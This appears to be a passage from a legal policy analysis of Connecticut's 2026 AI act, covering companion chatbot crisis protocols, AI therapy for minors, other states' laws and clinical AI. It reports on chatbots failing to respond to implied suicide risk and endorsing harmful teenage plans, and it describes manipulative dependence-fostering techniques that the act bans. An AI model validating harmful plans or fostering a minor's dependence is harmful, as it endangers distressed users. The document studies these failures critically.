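These tests used single, explicit questions, but people in distress are often less explicit and reveal their risk gradually. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on such disclosures and found that chatbots responded best when the risk was plainly high or plainly low. They did worse when people hinted at it or spread the warning signs over several messages, as teenagers tend to do. In one study, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to prompts that only implied a risk, such as one that mentioned a lost job and asked about high bridges. Another study found that unsafe content increased as conversations went on.

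The act's word "clearly" therefore makes the duty more workable, because an operator can reasonably be expected to catch explicit statements and the review found that chatbots have become better at responding to them. But the word also excludes many of the disclosures that chatbots handle worst. In the studies that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed, companion products also did worse than general chatbots and rarely offered crisis resources unless the user asked.

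Chatbots marketed for health do not necessarily respond better to a suicidal crisis. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, describe a 2025 evaluation of 29 commercial chatbot agents, none of which met the criteria for an adequate response to such a crisis. Zuromski and colleagues report that most of the chatbots in that evaluation offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong.

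Dedicated detectors can do much better, at least on test material. Sona, a mental health chatbot, has a second AI model read each conversation after it ends and alert a human team if it finds signs of danger. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested this detector on conversations that four clinical experts had labeled. The detector caught all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and raised two false alarms among the 309 with no sign of danger. These figures exclude the ambiguous conversations, which are the hardest to classify, and all three researchers list a digital therapeutics company as their affiliation.

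Even a detector this accurate would raise many false alarms in ordinary use, because few conversations involve suicide. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 conversations contain a clear disclosure. At the rates in the Sona test, the detector would catch all 20 but also flag about 65 others, so three out of four alerts would be wrong. This may be acceptable if the only result is an unnecessary message about 988. The act does not penalize needless referrals, so a cautious operator will set its detector to flag too many conversations rather than too few.

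The Sona study also suggests that monitoring conversations is not enough. In its second phase, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used the chatbot for 30 days. Of the system's 284 alerts, 50 came from what participants said in conversation and 234 came from a standard questionnaire that asks directly about thoughts of death or self-harm. When clinicians followed up on alerts with a fuller assessment, 42% of the results were negative and only one of 71 showed acute risk. Still, many participants disclosed such thoughts when asked, and § 5 requires a companion to respond to what users express but not to ask about these thoughts.

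### Whether referrals help

The act treats a referral as the main response to a crisis, but there is little evidence that people act on one. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, even though chatbots had referred them, and some found the referral distressing. Because the interviewees had chosen a chatbot over a person, the interviews cannot show how often referrals work for people in general. The review found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend.

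Crisis services also have a mixed record. According to the review, text-based services appear to reduce distress in the short term, but there is insufficient evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior among young people. This is a fairly candid admission, since Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, which provides such a service.

Sona's approach went well beyond what § 5 requires. Clinicians tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert, on average. Glasner and colleagues report that clinicians reached only 31% of those who triggered alerts in the first phase and 42% in the second, when they also used text messages. In the first phase, 56 people did not answer the phone and got an email with crisis resources instead, which two acknowledged. Others may have used the phone number in the email without replying. The study had no comparison group, so it could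 not show whether the alerts and outreach prevented harm.

One case suggests that persistence can help. A participant did not respond to calls, emails or texts after a first alert. After another alert a month later, the participant replied to a text and described a concrete plan. The clinician arranged for a local crisis service and the police to check on the participant in person. An AI companion could comply with § 5 by showing this person a phone number both times.

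Referral still has some value. It costs almost nothing, and Zuromski and colleagues consider it the bare minimum. They suggest testing a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counselor, and conversations that address why someone is reluctant to seek help. If such methods prove effective and become standard, the act's reference to clinical best practices could require them for repeat referrals. That reference is the strongest part of the protocol for now, because it allows the requirements to become stricter without an amendment.

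### Whether repeated notices help

There is even less evidence on notices. Zuromski and colleagues' review mentions no test of repeated reminders that a chatbot is AI, and it is unclear why legislators chose intervals of one and three hours.

Disclosing that a caller is AI clearly helps an older patient who thinks that a nurse is on the phone. But many people who grow attached to a companion chatbot already know it is AI, and some may prefer it for that reason. Zuromski and colleagues cite work suggesting that barriers to seeking help, such as stigma and fear of hospitalization, may lead people in crisis to choose a chatbot over a human. Hourly reminders that they are talking to AI give these users no new information. An automatic reminder could also appear just as a teenager is describing suicidal thoughts, and it might feel like a rejection.

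However, people may not absorb a disclosure they see only once. Sona told its users in advance that a clinician might contact them, but some interviewees who remembered reading this were still surprised when it happened. This is weak evidence for repeating disclosures, because there were only seven interviews and the notice was about human involvement rather than AI. The permanent label seems to be the best of the act's options, because a confused user can always check it and it never interrupts.

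### Companion chatbot laws in other states

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists 11 states with laws on consumer chatbots as of June 2026, including Connecticut. Hawaii has since joined them, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). New York's law took effect first, on November 5, 2025, and California's followed on January 1, 2026, according to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (Orrick, 2026). Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on the same day as Connecticut's companion rules.

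| | Connecticut | Washington (HB 2225) | Oregon (SB 1546) | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic definition | Gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship | Same | Simulates a relationship by remembering the user, raising emotional topics unprompted and discussing personal matters | Like Connecticut's, but must also be capable of meeting social needs | Similar to Oregon's |
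| Crisis protocol | Suicide, self-harm and imminent violence | Suicide and self-harm, including eating disorders | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| AI notices | Only if a reasonable person would be misled; hourly for minors and three-hourly for adults, or a permanent label | Always; hourly for minors, three-hourly for adults | If a reasonable person would be misled; three-hourly for minors, with a reminder to take a break | If a reasonable person would be misled; three-hourly for known minors, with a reminder to take a break | Three-hourly for all users |
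| Publication | Protocol | Protocol and number of referrals | Protocol and yearly report with number of referrals | Protocol; yearly report to the state from July 2027 | None |
| Private lawsuits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The details for the three western states come mainly from *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), which sets out the wording of their laws side by side. Connecticut's basic definition and its ban on claiming to be human are nearly the same as Washington's, and its rule for repeated expressions of risk looks like a milder version of Oregon's. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, Oregon requires "additional intervention," while Connecticut requires only another, better referral.

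Notice intervals vary among the newer laws. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require notices every three hours for all users, while Idaho and Nebraska require them at that interval only for minors. MultiState also lists Georgia as requiring them every three hours for all users, but Gluck and Fryc record hourly notices for minors there. Rhode Island is the only other state that MultiState lists as extending the crisis protocol to violence against others.

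Washington's law is stricter than Connecticut's on dangerous information. It requires reasonable measures against output that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it, including factual answers about methods, which Connecticut's wording may not cover. Washington also requires notices even if nobody could mistake the companion for a human, and it does not offer the permanent label as an alternative. A company that serves both states will probably follow Washington's schedule in both.

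The same health product can be classified differently under each state's definition. For example, the diabetes coach with a cartoon face is probably exempt from Connecticut's rules as a narrow tool. Washington has no exclusion for narrow tools or treatment support, so the coach is probably a companion there if it remembers its users. In Oregon, its classification may depend on whether it asks unprompted questions about the user's feelings. A maker that sells the coach nationally would therefore need a crisis protocol for Washington, and could leave the protocol on in Connecticut at little extra cost.

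Of the three states whose laws start in January 2027, Connecticut requires the least information from operators. Washington and Oregon will require operators to publish how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, and California will collect the same figure, while Connecticut requires only the protocol. The counts would not show how many people a detector missed, but a handful of referrals from a companion with millions of users would raise questions. Without the counts, the Attorney General will have to rely on complaints, investigations and figures that operators publish for other states.

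The laws differ most in their remedies. In Washington, an injured user can seek an injunction and actual damages, and a court may award up to three times those damages, with the increase capped at $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. California allows $1,000 per violation, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*. Oregon's law also provides for private suits and statutory damages, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). If a companion chatbot fails to address an explicit statement of suicidal intent, a family in those states, unlike one in Connecticut, may be able to sue under the chatbot law itself.

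## AI that offers mental health services to minors

Section 6 of the act restricts AI companions that offer mental health services to people under 18. From January 1, 2027, an operator that knows or has reason to believe a user is a minor must take measures to stop its companion from offering these services, unless the companion meets four conditions. The conditions don't require evidence that the product works or supervision by a clinician. The committee's version of the bill required both, but the legislature dropped these requirements before passing it.

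### The rule and its four conditions

The operator's measures must "meet or exceed industry standards", but the act does not identify the standards or the industry. An operator might cite the safeguards of other chatbot companies, while the Attorney General might cite those of therapy apps. As with the crisis protocol in § 5, a single lapse is probably not a breach. Garfunkel Wild's alert slightly overstates the rule by describing it as a ban with exceptions.

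In the text that the Connecticut General Assembly enacted, a companion may offer mental health services to minors only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The companion is "designed to deliver mental health services to users".
2. Its developers follow clinical best practices and have set up "clear lines of accountability" for any harm that it causes.
3. Its functions, limitations and data privacy policies are readily accessible to the user and to the user's treating licensed mental health professional.
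4. At the start of each interaction, it clearly and conspicuously displays a statement that it is not a licensed mental health professional, and nobody markets or designates it as a substitute for one.

The design condition probably has the largest effect. A general assistant is not designed to deliver mental health services, so it cannot qualify, however carefully it responds. If it counts as a companion, its operator must try to stop it from offering these services to known minors. A purpose-built therapy app can qualify even if nobody has tested it in a trial.

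The accountability condition applies to the developers, but the state holds the operator responsible. A hospital that runs a vendor's therapy app for teenagers therefore needs to find out how the vendor built it. The act does not define "clear lines of accountability". They could include a named clinical director, a complaints process or insurance, but the condition does not expressly require anyone to compensate an injured child.

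The reference to a "treating" professional implies that the teenager has one, but § 6 does not require this. For a teenager with no therapist, an operator could presumably comply by publishing the information where any professional could find it. The same wording made more sense in the committee version, which required a professional to supervise every minor who used the companion.

An operator has a defense if, before providing the companion, it knew or had reason to believe that the user was an adult. If someone signs up as a 19-year-old and later mentions ninth-grade homework, the operator could argue that only its belief at sign-up matters. The Attorney General could answer that the operator provides the companion again at each session, and that after the homework comment it has reason to believe the user is a minor.

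### Bans on discouraging help and fostering dependence

A therapy app that meets the four conditions is still subject to the rest of § 6. Its operator must also take measures to stop it from discouraging a minor from seeking mental health services from a licensed professional or help from "an appropriate adult". This requirement clearly covers an app that tells a teenager "you don't need a therapist, you have me". Advice to avoid a particular adult, such as an abusive stepfather, should be acceptable because that adult is not an appropriate source of help.

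The operator must also guard against eight manipulative techniques intended to prolong a minor's use. For example, the companion may not try to isolate the minor from family or friends, make the minor rely on it exclusively for emotional support, or simulate loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to leave. It also may not praise the minor excessively, encourage the minor to keep secrets from parents or other trusted adults, or discourage breaks. A separate clause covers romantic and sexual interactions.

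Some of these techniques resemble ordinary treatment. A therapist may ask a patient to practice a skill every day, and an app may send reminders to do so. But Section 6 lists "prompting or reminding" a minor to use the companion for emotional support, as well as suggesting that the minor return frequently. The operator's best defense is that the reminders are intended to make treatment work, not to extend the interaction. That defense would be more convincing if the reminders stopped when the program ended.

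The draft amendment LCO 4063 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) listed the eight techniques as examples within a wider ban on manipulation, but the act bans only those eight. The act also omits the committee version's ban on putting validation of a user's beliefs or desires ahead of "factual accuracy or the user's safety". That ban may have been the most useful one for therapy chatbots, which can harm a distressed teenager simply by agreeing with them.

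### What counts as a mental health service

The act defines a mental health service as one that an operator provides to "arrest, reverse, ameliorate or stabilize a patient's psychiatric disability". The definition lists examples, including counseling, medication, crisis intervention and peer support. It also covers anything else that would "require a license" if a human provided it.

The act does not define "psychiatric disability," and other Connecticut laws define it in different ways. One statute, reproduced by FindLaw, covers anyone with a disorder in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. That definition would include many teenagers with anxiety disorders, but it applies only to a short list of other sections. The state's commitment law uses a narrower definition. According to the Treatment Advocacy Center's *Connecticut simplified statute* (2026), it covers a mental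 or emotional condition that substantially impairs a person's ability to function and requires care and treatment, and it excludes people who are dependent on alcohol or drugs.

A third statute in the Connecticut General Assembly's compilation refers to "children with mental disorders and adults with psychiatric disabilities". An operator could cite this wording to argue that only adults have psychiatric disabilities, but a court would almost certainly reject the argument because it would leave a rule about minors with nothing to regulate. The broad, diagnostic meaning seems to fit § 6 best, because a narrow one would exclude much of the treatment that teenagers receive.

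The license test may extend the definition further. Connecticut requires a license for professional counseling, which its General Assembly defines to include treatment of emotional or interpersonal "difficulties that interfere with mental health and human development". Such difficulties need not amount to a disorder. If the test can be met without a psychiatric disability, it would cover an AI companion that counsels a teenager through a parent's divorce. But the act presents licensed services as examples of treatment for a psychiatric disability, so an operator could argue that the definition always requires one.

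The licensing law also has exceptions that are hard to apply to software. For instance, it requires no license for someone taking part in unpaid counseling, so the maker of a free chatbot might argue that a human volunteer could do the same work without a license. That argument would not help much if the chatbot treats a diagnosed disorder, because the act names counseling as a mental health service whether or not anyone charges for it.

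Section 6 also covers crisis intervention, which creates a more serious difficulty. When a 16-year-old tells a general companion about a suicide plan, § 5 requires a referral. If the companion also helps the teenager write a safety plan or talks through the next hour with them, it may be offering crisis intervention, which § 6 requires the operator to prevent. A referral alone must be lawful, or the two sections would conflict. A cautious operator would therefore have the companion give the referral and say little else, which may not be best for the teenager.

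### Three cases

If a 15-year-old asks a companion for help calming down before an exam and it teaches a breathing exercise, this is probably not a mental health service. Nerves before an exam are not a disorder, and a sports coach can teach breathing exercises without a license. The result changes if the teenager mentions a diagnosis of panic disorder and the companion sets up a daily program to reduce the attacks. The exercise may be the same, but its purpose is now to treat a psychiatric disability. The case of a teenager who is "anxious all the time" but has no diagnosis is less clear, and the companion cannot reliably classify its help as a mental health service or not.

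A school wellbeing bot that asks pupils each morning how they feel and remembers their answers is harder to classify. It may not be a companion, since one exclusion covers chatbots that a business uses only for listed purposes, including education. If it is a companion, asking about mood and alerting a school counselor is probably not treatment, but working through a pupil's negative thoughts over several weeks looks much more like counseling. The vendor could argue that the licensing law exempts people working within the scope of another state license or certificate, which may include school counselors. That argument is weak because the exemption still requires a professional credential. The vendor also could not plausibly claim to have thought the pupils were adults.

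The definition of a mental health service applies most clearly when a clinic treats a 16-year-old for obsessive-compulsive disorder and provides an app to coach the patient through exercises between visits. This use involves a patient, a diagnosis and a treatment, and it also has the most professional oversight. Unless the treatment-support exclusion applies, the app must meet the four conditions, and a well-run clinic should be able to satisfy them. It is easier to argue that a chatbot that discusses an undiagnosed teenager's unhappiness every night provides no mental health service.

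### From clinical trials to "clinical best practices"

The drafts show the legislature moving from supervision by a professional, to supervision plus trial evidence, and then to neither.

| Version | Operator's duty | Clinical standard | Licensed professional's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee bill (LCO 1886) | Not to provide a companion that could foreseeably offer the services | None | Direct supervision of the services |
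| Committee version (File 338) | Same | Trial data showing safety and efficacy | Assesses the minor, instructs the minor to use the companion as part of a treatment plan, and supervises its use and effects |
| LCO 4063 | To take reasonable measures against offering them | Same as committee version | Same as committee version |
| LCO 4261 | Same as LCO 4063 | Clinical best practices | None |
| Amendment "A" and the act | To take measures that meet or exceed industry standards | Clinical best practices | None |

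The committee version, printed as File 338 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), would have required "robust, independent, peer-reviewed clinical trial data" showing the particular companion's safety and efficacy in "specific conditions and populations". A trial in depressed adults would not have been enough for an app that treats anxious 14-year-olds. No draft before Amendment "A" defined a mental health service, so it was unclear which products the stricter rules would have covered.

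The committee's report gives only a general reason for protecting minors, which is their "particular vulnerability" to harm from chatbots. The Connecticut General Assembly's report also summarizes testimony from Senate Democrats about minors whose AI companions had encouraged them to attempt suicide. Neither explains why trial data later disappeared.

The change removed the state's only requirement that a product help its users. "Clinical best practices" describes how developers work, and a developer can hire psychologists, adapt a respected therapy manual and still build something ineffective. Best practices for generative AI with adolescents are also unsettled, so developers have considerable freedom to choose which authority to follow. Without an assessment by a professional, nobody has to check whether a teenager is too ill for the app or has a condition it wasn't designed to treat.

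Leaving out the committee's rule also had benefits. The rule would have limited these companions to teenagers who already had a licensed professional, excluding those with the least access to care. It would also have been hard to apply to products that change often, because a new underlying model might behave differently from the one tested in the trial. Under the act, a developer can improve its app without waiting for another study.

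For adults, the act has no equivalent of the four conditions. A companion can offer to treat an 18-year-old's depression as long as its operator complies with the crisis and disclosure rules in § 5. A high school senior therefore loses the protection of § 6 on turning 18, perhaps in the middle of treatment.

### AI therapy laws in other states

Four states enacted laws on AI therapy or health advice in 2025. Unlike § 6, all four protect adults as well as minors.

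| Law | Approach to AI | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy; they may use AI for administrative and supplementary support | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Companies may not program AI to provide care that would count as professional mental health care from a person, or claim that it can | Up to $15,000 per violation |
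| Utah, HB 452 | Mental health chatbots may operate, with disclosures and limits on advertising and sales of users' data | Up to $2,500 per violation in administrative fines |
| California, AB 489 | AI may not imply that its care or advice comes from a licensed health professional | Professional licensing boards |

Illinois's law differs the most from Connecticut's. It prohibits even licensed therapists from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. The clinic's app for obsessive-compulsive disorder would probably be unlawful there, even though a therapist prescribed it and follows the results. The law exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, which gives companies a reason to call their products "wellness" tools.

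Nevada's law has a similar effect on companies, and it also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of school counselors, psychologists or social workers. Schools might still be able to use a bot that only reports pupils' moods to a counselor, but they could not use one that counsels pupils.

Utah's approach is closest to Connecticut's because it regulates mental health chatbots without banning them. In Utah, a company can gain a legal defense by filing a detailed policy with the state. The policy must cover matters such as testing and the role of licensed therapists in development, which gives developers a reason to involve clinicians. Connecticut requires best practices but has no filing that would show officials how a developer interprets them.

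California's law deals with false credentials rather than the quality of care. Connecticut already had a narrower rule of this kind in its counseling statute, which forbids unlicensed people to use titles that the public could reasonably confuse with a professional counselor's license. The state could try to apply that rule to a company that calls its chatbot a "professional counselor", whatever the user's age.

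### Evidence that AI therapy helps

The best-known trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025), tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The participants were 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 had access to Therabot for four weeks, and the other 104 went on a waiting list. The table shows the average change in symptom scores after four weeks, with a separate scale for each condition.

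| Condition | Therabot | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.1 | −2.6 |
| Anxiety | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Eating disorder risk | −9.8 | −1.7 |

These differences are large, and they persisted four weeks later. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average, which suggests they found it worthwhile. But people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, so the trial could not separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of attention and hope. It also did not compare Therabot with a human therapist.

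The trial's conditions were safer than those the act requires. Staff monitored the conversations and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. They stepped in another 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, including medical advice. A company could offer a similar chatbot to Connecticut teenagers without anyone monitoring the conversations, unless clinical best practices turn out to require monitoring.

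Therabot might not have satisfied the committee version even for adults. The researchers who ran the trial had also developed the chatbot, so the data were arguably not "independent". The trial included only adults, which would have been a further obstacle to using Therabot with minors.

Some evidence also supports using AI alongside human care. Habicht and colleagues (2025) studied 244 patients in group therapy in England's public health service. Those who used a generative AI app between sessions attended more sessions and were more likely to recover than those who used standard worksheets. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the app's users may have done better because they were more motivated. This arrangement is closer to the clinic's app than to a chatbot used alone.

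There is much less research on adolescents. Nicol and colleagues (2022) tested a version of Woebot, a chatbot with scripted responses, on fewer than 20 adolescents with depressive symptoms. The study showed that teenagers in primary care would use the chatbot, but it was far too small to establish that it worked. Results from scripted chatbots are also weak evidence about the safety of generative ones, which can produce responses that no clinician has reviewed.

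### Teenagers' use and failures in audits

Many young people already ask chatbots for mental health advice without waiting for trials. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (2025). About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, including 22% of those aged 18 to 21. Of all who had asked, two-thirds did so at least monthly and 93% found the advice helpful.

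People can feel helped without getting better, and a chatbot that always agrees with them may be especially pleasant to use. The survey question was also much broader than the act's definition, because most sadness is not a psychiatric disability. Still, the figures suggest that general chatbots, which can never meet the design condition, already provide much of the help that § 6 is meant to direct to specialist products.

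For *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as three fictional teenagers to test how ten therapy and companion chatbots respond to harmful proposals. Across the three roles, he presented six proposals to each chatbot. The chatbots endorsed the proposal in 19 of the 60 cases (32%), and none of the ten opposed all six.

Every chatbot opposed a teenager's wish to try cocaine, but nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, and three supported a boy's wish to date his teacher. The chatbots opposed a familiar danger but often supported one that looked like a personal preference. The committee's abandoned ban on putting validation ahead of safety addressed this failure. Under the act, the Attorney General would have to argue that such a chatbot breached a narrower ban, or that its developers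 had not followed clinical best practices. The second argument is available only if the chatbot was offering a mental health service.

The test involved one researcher playing three roles, so it cannot show how often real teenagers receive such advice, and companies have updated their chatbots since then. But it included the kind of indirect sign of risk that a crisis detector would miss, because staying in one's room is not an explicit threat of suicide.

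### The FDA's November 2025 meeting

The Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), discussed some of the same questions at a November 6, 2025 meeting on generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, had by then authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI to treat a mental health condition.

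The FDA asked the panel to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. It then varied the case, for instance by making the chatbot available without a prescription. The panel discussed what evidence a company should provide before sale, how the product should be monitored afterward, and when a human should step in. The starting case was more cautious than § 6 because it involved an adult, a diagnosis and a prescriber. Connecticut's conditions allow a companion to treat a minor without a prescriber, though they arguably require a diagnosis.

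The panel only advises the FDA, so its meeting created no duties for companies. The meeting matters for Connecticut mainly because it could influence what counts as "clinical best practices" under the act. If the FDA comes to expect trials and human backup for these products, the Attorney General could argue that developers who provide neither fall short of that standard.

### Should only licensed people provide therapy?

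The argument for reserving therapy to licensed professionals is based on the premise that bad therapy can do serious harm and that a distressed teenager may not recognize it. Clark's results support this. Defenders of AI can fairly reply that human therapists also make harmful mistakes, so what matters is how the error rates compare. Nobody has measured those rates in adolescents well enough to compare them.

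The next premise is that licensing reduces the harm. A Connecticut counselor needs a graduate degree, 3,000 hours of supervised postgraduate experience and a passing score on an examination, and can lose the license for misconduct. A chatbot has no license that the state could revoke. The reply is that licensing suits people because the state cannot test them in every situation, while regulators can test a product on thousands of cases and withdraw it everywhere at once. This seems right in principle, but Connecticut's act does not currently require such testing of therapy companions.

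The opposing argument is that, for teenagers who receive no mental health care, the alternative to a therapy chatbot is a general chatbot or nothing. McBain and colleagues note that about 40% of American adolescents with major depression receive no such care. Critics can answer that shortages are not permanent, and that a school with a cheap bot may feel less pressure to hire a counselor. Section 6 forbids marketing a companion as a substitute for a professional, but it does not stop a school from using a companion as one.

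The remaining premise is that a therapy chatbot is better than nothing. The Therabot trial is good evidence of this for supervised adults, because it compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is close to no treatment. It is much weaker evidence for unsupervised 14-year-olds, who may also be more likely than adults to become attached to a chatbot or to give up on finding human help after a bad experience.

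The shortage of professionals' time is a strong reason not to require a professional for every user. It is a weaker reason to drop the requirement for trial data, since one good trial can support treatment for thousands of teenagers without using a therapist's time for each of them. The legislature could have removed supervision and still required some form of evidence, perhaps with a provisional period for new products. Instead, LCO 4261 removed both requirements, and the act followed it.

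## AI in diagnosis, treatment and messages to patients

Suppose a patient in Hartford sees a slightly high potassium level in a private hospital's online portal and writes to ask whether it matters. AI uses the question and the patient's record to draft a reply saying the result is probably harmless and suggesting a repeat test in a month. A doctor skims the draft and sends it. Public Act 26-15 does not require anyone to tell the patient that AI wrote the reply, nor does it require the hospital to test the drafting tool for bias or the doctor to read the draft.

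### Duties that stop short of private care

The act's rules on disclosure and bias apply to uses of AI other than diagnosis, treatment and messages to patients. In the text the Connecticut General Assembly enacted, the duties to tell people about AI cover AI companions (§ 5) and hiring tools (§§ 9 and 10). Section 15, on embedded data that identifies AI-made content, covers only images, audio and video, so it could not apply to a written reply to a patient. Bias testing comes up in §§ 13 and 14, as evidence in job discrimination cases, and in § 37, on the state's own systems.

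The Act uses the phrase "human oversight" only in two definitions, one of catastrophic risks from the largest AI models and the other of AI for the state's inventory. Neither requires anyone to supervise a clinical tool. A state-run hospital may have further duties under § 38.

Clinical rules could still follow, because Section 18 set up a working group to review other states' AI laws and propose legislation by February 1, 2027. The group's 16 voting seats include some for the AI industry, labor and small business, but the act reserves none for clinicians, hospitals or patients.

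### The 2025 bill's rules for high-risk decisions

In 2025, the Connecticut General Assembly considered a bill that would have regulated some clinical AI. The General Law Committee's version of Senate Bill 2, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence*, applied mainly to "high-risk" systems, defined as those intended to make a "consequential decision" or to be a substantial factor in one. Such decisions included those with a material effect on a person's access to health care services.

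From October 1, 2026, the bill would have required developers of these systems, and the hospitals or practices that deployed them, to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It defined this as unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on a legally protected characteristic. Deployers would generally also have needed a risk management program, along with yearly impact assessments and checks for discrimination.

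Patients would have received notice before a high-risk system helped make a decision about them. After an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to explain the main reasons and how much the system contributed. Patients would have been able to correct wrong data and appeal a decision based on that data, with human review if technically feasible. The bill made an exception where an appeal was not in the patient's interest, such as when delay might endanger the patient's life.

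These duties were narrow. The duty of reasonable care covered only discrimination, so a sepsis alarm that missed half of all cases in every group of patients would not have breached it. The bill required human review only on appeal. The duties would probably not have applied to the potassium reply, since it explains a result and does not decide who gets care. A separate section required disclosure of AI "intended to interact with consumers", but a tool that drafts text for a doctor interacts with the doctor, not the patient.

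In its testimony *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Connecticut Hospital Association claimed that an earlier draft of the bill reached "practically every use of AI in healthcare" and asked for a full exemption. It listed five uses that it said the draft would obstruct. The table compares them with the committee's later text.

| Use | Would it have been high-risk? |
|---|---|
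| Flagging possible cancers on scans | Arguable. A flag helps with diagnosis, but it may also decide who gets follow-up care first. |
| Predicting theft of drugs | Probably not as a health care decision, although using it to discipline staff could affect employment. |
| Scheduling and reducing missed appointments | Probably yes, if predictions about patients determine who gets an appointment and when. |
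| Managing refills and detecting drug interactions | Arguable for changes to refills, and probably not for a warning to the prescriber. |
| Simulated patients for medical students | No. The tool makes no decision about a real patient's care. |

On this reading, the association overstated its case, but its concern about uncertainty was reasonable. Two of its five examples depend on the meaning of "access", a term the bill did not define.

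### Health exemptions in the 2025 bill

The association also called the bill's exceptions for health care confusing, and the committee's text partly supports this criticism. It exempted high-risk systems that the FDA had approved, authorized or cleared, as well as research to support an FDA application. It also exempted systems that met federal health technology standards at least as strict as the bill. Health insurers counted as compliant if they maintained an AI program that met the Insurance Commissioner's requirements.

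The exemption closest to everyday medicine covered telehealth companies and "covered entities" (which include most hospitals and doctors) under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. They were exempt when they gave AI-generated recommendations that a provider had to act on, provided that the recommendations were "not considered to be high risk". Because most of the bill's duties applied only to high-risk systems, this exemption removed very few of them. Anyone who relied on an exemption had to prove that it applied.

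Senators tried several approaches to health care. A draft amendment by Senator Maroney, LCO 8464, kept health care services on the list of consequential decisions but replaced the duty of care with an incentive. Companies that followed a recognized risk framework or took other listed precautions could have avoided punitive damages in discrimination suits under CUTPA, unless they acted with gross negligence or worse.

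Eight Republican senators proposed a different compromise in LCO 8447. It would have exempted health care providers that had a program for managing AI's safety and discrimination risks and let the Department of Public Health inspect the program on request. This seems the best of the proposals for clinical care because it covered safety as well as discrimination and gave oversight to an agency with medical expertise. However, the only stated penalty for a poor program was losing the exemption.

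The version of the bill that the Senate passed in May 2025 dropped the duties of reasonable care and took health care services off the list of consequential decisions, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It kept disclosure duties for other businesses but exempted HIPAA covered entities and their business associates, the contractors that handle patient data for them. If it had become law, private hospitals would have had almost no new duties toward patients.

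### Why the 2024 and 2025 bills failed

The 2024 bill, also numbered Senate Bill 2, would have required developers to use reasonable care starting in July 2025 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024). It passed the Senate on a party-line vote and died in the House. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributed its failure there to a standoff between House Speaker Matt Ritter and Governor Lamont, who feared the bill would hinder innovation.

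After a late-night deal, the 2025 bill had bipartisan support in the Senate (CT Mirror, 2025), but Lamont again threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. His chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, had said it was "too early" for Connecticut to regulate (Hartford Business Journal, *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*). The business association CBIA shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of state laws (CBIA, *AI Regulatory Measure Fails*, 2025).

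Health care does not seem to have decided the bill's outcome. The Senate had met the hospitals' main demand before the bill reached the House, and the administration's published objections were about innovation and timing. Critics on the other side included Senator Gary Winfield, who voted for the compromise but said it had "a glaring hole", according to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*. The same report quotes Lamont calling the state's existing consumer protection laws "really strong".

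The privacy group EPIC had supported the stronger bill. Its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* argued that residents have no way to know whether companies use AI in decisions about their health care. This is still largely true for residents who receive private care.

### Malpractice and licensing

Spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug, can raise potassium to dangerous levels. If the potassium reply overlooks that the patient takes it, waiting a month for another test could be a serious mistake. Connecticut's malpractice statute requires doctors to provide care that reasonably prudent doctors in the same field would accept as appropriate. The doctor who sent the reply is responsible for its advice whether AI, a nurse or the doctor wrote it, and blaming the software is a poor defense when the drug is in the patient's record.

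The same standard could eventually favor using AI. If most radiologists come to rely on a tool that finds cancers they would otherwise miss, a radiologist who refuses to use it may have to justify that choice.

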